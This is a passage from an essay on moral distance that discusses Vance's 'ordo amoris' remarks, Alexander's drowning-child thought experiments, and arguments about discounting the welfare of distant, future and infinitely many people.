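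Rory Stewart, a podcast host and former British Conservative minister, called Vance's remarks a "bizarre take" on a passage in John's Gospel, "less Christian and more pagan tribal". The Religion Media Centre's *The Christian theology underpinning America First* also quotes Vance's reply, in which he told people to google "ordo amoris" and asked whether Stewart really thought he owed his own children no more than "a stranger who lives thousands of miles away".

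Hardly anyone would say yes, but Vance's question combines two differences, since the stranger is both unrelated to Stewart and far away. Stewart would still owe his children more if they moved thousands of miles away and the stranger moved in next door, so distance doesn't explain the difference in what he owes them.

Citizenship often doesn't match distance. Someone in Detroit lives across a river from the Canadians of Windsor, Ontario, but about 7,000 kilometres from fellow Americans in Honolulu. If a migrant without papers lives next door to an American family, Vance's list can be read as ranking him second, as their neighbour, or last, as part of the rest of the world. Patheos' *What Vance Got Wrong on Ordo Amoris* describes how this looks to a fleeing family: some Christians want to stop them from becoming physical neighbours, and so from being owed a neighbour's duties. Hartford's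 worry about refugees was similar, and a rule that favours people who are close also gives countries a reason to keep them out.

Vance also made two different claims. In the interview he put obligations in order, with the rest of the world coming "after that". Taken strictly, this is harsher than moral gravity, which gives even the farthest villager a trillionth of a claim. Family and country always have more needs, so the rest of the world would never receive anything. His later post said only that duties differ in strength. That is much easier to accept, and it is compatible with thinking that a stranger's life matters more than a child's fourth holiday of the year.

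Pope Francis answered on 10 February in his *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops* of the United States (Francis, 2025). He did not name Vance, but wrote that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He said we discover the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, which shows a love open to all without exception. He also accepted that a nation may defend itself against violent criminals and regulate migration.

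The parable is awkward evidence for either side of the argument about distance. The Samaritan helps a man from a hostile people, which counts against limiting love to one's own group. But he finds the man wounded on the road in front of him, as Singer's passer-by finds the child in the pond. The story shows that a stranger can be a neighbour, but it doesn't settle what the Samaritan owed to wounded men on roads he never travelled. Francis includes those men by appealing to the equal dignity of every person, which is a separate premise. Equal dignity doesn't imply equal duties, since a mother can respect every child's dignity and feed only her own. The verse Stewart cites is also awkward evidence, because it praises a man who lays down his life for his friends.

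In *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, the theologian Stephen Pope (2026) argues that each Christian must order love responsibly in light of their own history, abilities and circumstances, and that any such order today must give high priority to the very poor, at home and abroad. On this reading, a parent may love her child most and still put a stranger's hunger ahead of her child's lesser wants.

An order of love is also less relevant to deportation than Vance suggested, because it concerns whom to help first when people can't help everyone. Deporting a man is doing something to him rather than declining to help him, and even Kamm does not think the duty to avoid harm varies with distance.

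### The cabin by the river

Alexander's 2025 essay *More Drowning Children* suggests another explanation for why nearby need feels more pressing. It discusses the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", an idea that the blogger Jaibot named after an interpretation of quantum mechanics. It holds that people are responsible for any problem they "touch", by getting involved in it or merely coming across it, and for no others. On this view, the walker who crosses the street is trying to avoid becoming responsible for the beggar.

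Alexander thinks this describes only part of how people judge. He imagines a cabin downstream of an enormous city, where a drowning child floats past every hour. A man whose house has burned down stays there for some months and saves one child a day, which raises the children's chance of survival from zero to one in 24. After returning to his rebuilt house, he sees a single child drowning in the local river, and this rescue would demand ten times as much of him as any at the cabin. Alexander expects most people to excuse him for letting the 37th child at the cabin drown but condemn him if he ignores the one at home, even though he touched both situations equally. Alexander thinks they judge differently because a first rescue makes someone feel good and look like a hero, and those rewards have run out by the 37th.

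Alexander completely rejects the Copenhagen view as a guide to action, calling its rules ways of looking good to other people. In one of his cases, the cabin's owner can spend $525 either to move it to a spot where nobody can hear the children or to cure a distant acquaintance's rare disease. Moving the cabin would spare him the blame but save no one, much like moving away from the beggar on the pavement.

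Alexander replaces these rules with a thought experiment borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. He imagines angelic intelligences who know that they will be born as humans but not which ones. They would agree to rescue drowning children, because the rescuer would only get wet while the child could die. For the same reason, they would agree that rich people should pay a modest share of their income into a common pot for people in terrible situations. None of them would know whether they'd be born rich in a comfortable American suburb or equally rich in Zimbabwe, surrounded by dying friends, so they would spread the burden evenly instead of leaving it to whoever lived closest.

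Nearness matters only in emergencies, when it determines who should help. If a child is drowning and only one person can get there in time, the group gives that person the job, just as a police force sends the closest officer. The child's location has no effect on how much the child matters.

Hutcheson and Alexander both start from concern for everyone and use closeness to turn it into practical help. But Hutcheson relied on warm feelings between people who know each other, so he had little to offer someone unknown to anyone able to help. Alexander's common pot is meant for such people. Dividing the work of helping by nearness works well when every needy person has someone nearby with the means to help, but Pettigrew's remark about where the world's wealth lies is a reminder that many do not.

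The pot does not exist, but Alexander concludes that we should probably still save a drowning child nearby, partly because other people follow that rule and we would expect them to save our children. Giving a portion of one's income as if the pot existed is "virtuous, but not obligatory". So we would owe help to the child in the pond but not to the child with an easily cured disease, which is close to the ordinary view that the thought experiments were supposed to challenge.

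Alexander's own thought experiment seems to support a stronger conclusion. People who might be born poor would care a great deal about what happens when most of the rich refuse to give, and would hardly agree to excuse the rest. A donor's modest share costs her the same whether or not her neighbours contribute, and it probably does more good when they don't, because the cheapest ways of saving lives still need money. Alexander could answer that an agreement binds people only while others keep it, but that would make the duty depend on reciprocity. The very poor can seldom return a favour, and the angels agreed to their terms without knowing who would be able to repay whom.

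A defender of partiality will have a different complaint, about the reason the agreement gives for parents to care for their children. The angels would surely assign children to their parents, who usually know and love them best, so the agreement can make room for family as well as for emergencies. But it would then make a mother responsible for her daughter because she is the person best placed to help. She may well be, though few mothers would recognise that as the reason they look after their daughters.

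## Distance in time, future generations and an infinite universe

The narrator of Alexander's *Newtonian Ethics* applies moral gravity only to distance in space and doesn't discuss distance in time. One early reader, jason, wondered whether it "works the same with near future vs far future", but nobody answered. Many economists give later events less weight. Some philosophers object that if a stranger matters no less because she lives 500 kilometres away, she should matter no less because she will live in 500 years.

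The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) drew this comparison in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He granted that distance in time often goes with facts that matter morally. But so does distance in space, since people usually live with their families and live closer to most fellow citizens than to most foreigners. Nobody concludes that we may care less about the effects of our acts "at some rate of n percent per yard", and Parfit thought a rate per year was just as hard to justify. In 2013, Alexander's narrator jokingly proposed something close to a rate per yard.

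Discounting by distance sounds ridiculous partly because the yard is such a short unit. At 1 percent per yard, a person a mile away would count for about a forty-millionth as much as a person on the doorstep. At 1 percent per thousand kilometres, Congolese villagers would count for only about a tenth less than people nearby to someone in New York. Changing the unit doesn't answer Parfit's challenge, though. Anyone who thinks that years reduce a person's importance and kilometres do not still has to explain the difference.

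One can also accept the analogy and draw the opposite conclusion. In *Moral Distance*, McGinn suggests that people in the 30th century have a weaker claim on us than people now, and he would not want governments to cut foreign aid for the sake of future generations. He imagines a woman who puts creatures on remote planets first and her family last. He thinks we could hardly prove her irrational, though she could not prove us irrational either. This is a weak defence, because two orderings can both be rational without being equally right. McGinn also concedes that distance in space and time may only correlate with closeness of relationship.

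### What a percentage per year does

Pure time preference means counting a benefit or harm less only because it comes later. Economists express it as a discount rate, the percentage by which the weight falls for each year of delay. At 1 percent a year, one life now counts as much as about 145 lives (1.01⁵⁰⁰) in 500 years. An inverse square law with a one-year unit discounts far more heavily over this period. It gives infinite weight to the present moment, as it did to the New Yorker at zero distance from herself, so the comparison has to start from a life one year away, which counts as much as 250,000 lives in 500 years.

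| Years ahead | Lives that equal one life now, at 1% a year | Lives that equal one life next year, under an inverse square law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1 million |
| 2,000 | 440 million | 4 million |

The percentage compounds, so it overtakes the inverse square law after about 1,465 years.

The inverse square law can also reverse preferences as time passes. Today, a life in year 10 outweighs a life in year 11 by 1.21 to 1. Nine years from now, those lives will be one and two years away, and the ratio will be 4 to 1. Suppose someone must choose between saving 100 people in year 10 and 200 people in year 11. Today they would choose the 200, but nine years from now they would choose the 100, without having learned anything new. With a constant discount rate of 1% a year, this can't happen, because the ratio between neighbouring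 years is always 1.01.

Even a constant discount rate lets people escape an obligation by delaying the harm, much as they could by crossing to the far pavement. Suppose a factory can store its poison in a tank that will leak next year and kill one person, or in one that will leak in 500 years and kill 100. At 1 percent a year, the second tank is the better choice, because the delay makes the 100 deaths together count for less than the one.

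### Growth, extinction and uncertainty

Most discount rates contain more than pure time preference. As Mogensen explains in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, economists usually start from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the overall discount rate, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. With η at 1, an extra dollar will then do them about a seventh as much good as it does people today. The beggar calculation relies on the same reasoning.

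Wealth is a reason to discount benefits to richer people, whenever they live. Its effect can differ between space and time, since people ten thousand kilometres from New York in the Congo are generally poorer than New Yorkers, while people a century from now will probably be richer. Parfit adds that some of our successors may not be better off, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

When the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus calculated how fast the world should cut its carbon emissions, Stern set δ at 0.1 percent a year and Nordhaus set it at 1.5 percent. One life now counts as much as 1.6 lives 500 years from now at Stern's rate, and as much as 1,710 at Nordhaus's.

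Stern's 0.1 percent represented the yearly chance of human extinction, not a preference for earlier lives. At that rate, there would be about a 61 percent chance that anyone is alive in 500 years to receive a benefit. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends discounting similarly, basing the rate on probabilities, which usually gives a lower figure than people's behaviour suggests.

Parfit didn't object to discounting improbable harms, but he thought an annual percentage was a bad way to do it. At 5 percent, he wrote, one death from nuclear waste next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is about 300 million, and reaching a billion takes about 425 years, but the conclusion is almost as outrageous. Someone might invent a cure for radiation sickness by then, which is a reason to predict fewer deaths, but any deaths that still occurred would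 matter just as much. Uncertainty also doesn't grow by a fixed percentage each year. A corroding tank, for instance, is more likely to have leaked in 400 years than in four.

He gave a similar answer about investment. If a policy will cause a genetic deformity in 20 years, a tenth of the eventual compensation, invested now, might grow into the full amount, so later deformities are cheaper to compensate. But if nobody is going to pay compensation, this doesn't matter, and a child's deformity in 20 years is as bad as one next year.

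The worry that an undiscounted future would demand too much is harder to dismiss. According to Mogensen, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference the present generation might have to save at least two-thirds of its income. Parfit replied that we should limit the sacrifice directly. If we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later, with the same sacrifice, the worry about demandingness gives us no reason to prevent the minor one instead.

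### The broken bottle and the bunker

The philosopher William MacAskill also compares distance in time with distance in space in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues for making the long-term future a moral priority. Alexander's *Book Review* (2022) compares MacAskill's main example with Singer's pond. In the example, a hiker drops a bottle on a trail, and a barefoot child will later cut herself on the glass. Most people think the hiker should pick up the shards whether the injury is a year or a thousand years away.

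Alexander quotes a sequel from the Effective Altruism Forum in which the hiker leaves the glass, comes back ten years later, and sees a child cut herself. He is relieved to learn that she is eight, because she did not exist when he dropped the bottle, but nobody would accept that excuse.

In both stories, however, the hiker created the danger, so they concern harm rather than help. Alexander asks in passing whether our intuitions change if someone else left the glass, which would be a better test of a duty to help. The hiker may feel less obliged to clean up a stranger's glass, but this seems equally true whether the child will come next week or in a thousand years.

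Other cases produce the opposite intuition. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, describes a woman trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can deactivate only one. Many of the people Lloyd discussed the case with would save the smaller town, although he says almost all philosophers who write about discounting reject the view behind that choice.

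Choosing the smaller town requires a discount rate of only about 0.26 percent a year. But seventy years would also give people time to evacuate the larger one. Lloyd asks readers to hold everything else equal, but some may still take evacuation into account, just as readers of Kamm's cases may doubt that her machine is infallible.

Survey answers are mixed too. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd re-examines, 64 percent of respondents judged a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years to be equally bad. But when Frederick asked how many lives saved 100 years from now would equal 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2 percent. Frederick suspected that asking the question led respondents to think future lives should count for less.

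Lloyd also offers a reason why closeness in time could matter when closeness in space does not. We can influence only future events that a signal no faster than light could reach. The woman in the bunker and the residents of the first town will share responsibility for almost all of the same events, but the residents of the second town cannot influence anything that happens in the seventy years before their missile fires. Lloyd thinks that this shared responsibility, like friendship, may create special duties. Two people who need rescue at the same future moment share the same amount of responsibility with their rescuer, wherever they are, so the argument gives no reason to save the nearer one.

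This answers Parfit's challenge, but it is unclear why sharing a set of events should create a bond between strangers. Lloyd admits he cannot yet define the degree of overlap, which is a serious gap if the future has no end. His argument also applies only to people who can act morally. A baby in the first town has no such responsibilities, so it would have no stronger claim than a baby in the second.

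### Kinship and people not yet born

Mogensen defends some time preference on the more familiar ground of kinship. The next generation will be our children, or our nephews and nieces, and later generations will be less and less closely related to us. If parents may put their children ahead of strangers, perhaps we may give each generation less weight than the one before. This "discounting for kinship" doesn't imply that later people have a lower moral status, just as Mogensen's own special concern for his wife doesn't imply that other women do.

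In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit took less than a page to dismiss the idea that obligation fades with distance in time. He and the economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the passage in 1992. One of his objections was that partiality has to level off, and he asked whether effects on the fifteenth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixteenth. We owe something even to strangers, he argued, and our own descendants should not count for less than strangers do.

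Mogensen accepts this. He calculates that at a constant discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, a descendant in 500 years would count for 1/1,710 as much as one of us, which would be acceptable only if we also put one of us ahead of 1,710 strangers alive today. He considers that excessive clan loyalty and suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500. Alexander reports MacAskill's estimate that 50 quadrillion people will live over the next 500 million years if the population stays the same. At 1/500 each, they would still count as much as 100 trillion people now.

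Parfit also objected that kinship should not affect how wrong it is to cause grave harm. He thought the American government should not move a nuclear test to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout would kill several foreigners instead of several Americans. Mogensen replies that relationships plainly do affect the ethics of harm. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not if the one were their own child. But a government's tie to its citizens is much weaker than a parent's tie to a child, and moving the test still seems wrong.

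Kinship also gives an American no reason to prefer a poor Bangladeshi alive today to one who will live in a century, since neither is a relative. Mogensen answers by considering everyone now alive as a group. He imagines two mothers who can together save two of three drowning people, though neither can save anyone alone. Each mother has one child among the three, and the third person is a stranger to both. Together the mothers have most reason to save their two children, though neither has any personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, the world's population might jointly have a reason to favour the next generation, who are its children.

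This may suit a climate treaty, although Mogensen leaves open whether humanity is the kind of group that can have reasons of its own. Even if it is, the reason is kinship, which is only correlated with when someone is born. If a couple's embryo stayed frozen for two centuries, the child would be as closely related to them as a child born this year. Like the daughter who moves to a distant city, the child would keep a full claim on the parents, although they would no longer be alive to fulfill it.

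A weight that levels off also produces reversals like those of the inverse square law, though milder ones. The philosopher John Broome considers such reversals incoherent in policymaking. Mogensen replies that a society in 2100 will consist of different people with different children, so it need not share our priorities. Lloyd compares this change in priorities to that of a man who endows a museum for his wife, an archaeologist, while knowing that he will outlive her and marry a cancer researcher. The man can foresee that his strongest obligations will change without being confused about what he owes either wife.

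Space and time also differ in reciprocity, since a foreigner alive today could in principle return a favour and someone born in 2500 could not. The philosopher Julian Baggini, reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, complains that MacAskill dismisses both special relationships and reciprocity in a single page. But someone born in 3500 is no less able to return a favour than someone born in 2500, so reciprocity could justify a single discount for everyone who lives after us, but not a discount that grows each year. And if being unable to return a favour weakened a person's claim to help, it would weaken the starving villagers' claims too.

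Our choices also affect who will exist. A climate policy changes when people meet and have children, and after a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy. If those people have lives worth living, it is hard to say that the policy left any of them worse off. Lloyd reports that Duncan Purves defends discounting on this basis, because the later people live, the more likely they are to owe their existence to the policy. But this argument would apply only to choices that affect who is born, and the eight-year-old on the trail would have existed whether or not the hiker picked up the glass. Mogensen uses the same problem to question Parfit's appeal to grave harms, but adds that it would be absurd to ignore the welfare of future people just because our choices determine who they are.

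### An infinite universe

One reader joked that moral gravity explains why we never worry about parallel universes, and Alexander replied that this was roughly where the idea came from. Someone called Luke had been discussing the problem that an infinitely large universe would contain infinite happiness and infinite suffering, so nothing we did could change either total. Alexander had suggested that one solution might be to make moral relevance decrease with distance.

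An inverse square law fails at this if people are spread evenly through space. Let ρ be the number of people per unit of volume and r₀ the reference distance. A thin shell of thickness dr at distance r contains 4πr²ρ dr people, each with a weight of (r₀/r)². Their combined weight is

4πr²ρ dr × (r₀/r)² = 4πρr₀² dr

The distance r cancels out because a shell ten times as far away holds a hundred times as many people, each with a hundredth of the weight. Every shell therefore adds the same amount, and the total out to a distance R is 4πρr₀²R, which grows without limit. For the same reason, an infinite, unchanging universe with evenly scattered stars would have a bright night sky.

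If moral weight falls as a power of distance, it has to fall faster than the cube for the total to stay finite. With the fourth power and the essay's reference distance of ten metres, each Congolese villager would count for a trillionth of a trillionth as much to a New Yorker as someone ten metres away. But a discount of 1 percent per light year would also keep the total finite, and it would give everyone on Earth practically the same weight, because ten thousand kilometres is about a billionth of a light year. So even if an infinite universe required us to discount for distance, that would not excuse the New Yorker for ignoring the villagers.

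This solution still has a flaw. People suffering on a planet 5,000 light years away would count for almost nothing, only because we wanted a finite total. Parfit made the same objection to discounting the future to avoid excessive sacrifice. We could compare the difference each act makes instead of comparing totals. Saving one villager, if it changes nothing else, makes the world better by one life, however much happiness exists elsewhere. This comparison becomes harder if an act's effects spread forever.

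Applied to time, the inverse square law does produce a finite total. If the population is steady, the yearly weights add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which is π²/6, or about 1.64. An endless future would then count for only 1.64 times as much as next year. With a discount rate of 1 percent a year, it would count for as much as 100 undiscounted years. On MacAskill's assumption of ten billion people per century, the endless future would count for as much as ten billion people at the 1 percent rate, but only 164 million under the inverse square law. The more moderate discounts that Lloyd and Mogensen defend would not give a finite total, because both level off above zero, and an endless series of years at 1/500 each still adds up to infinity.
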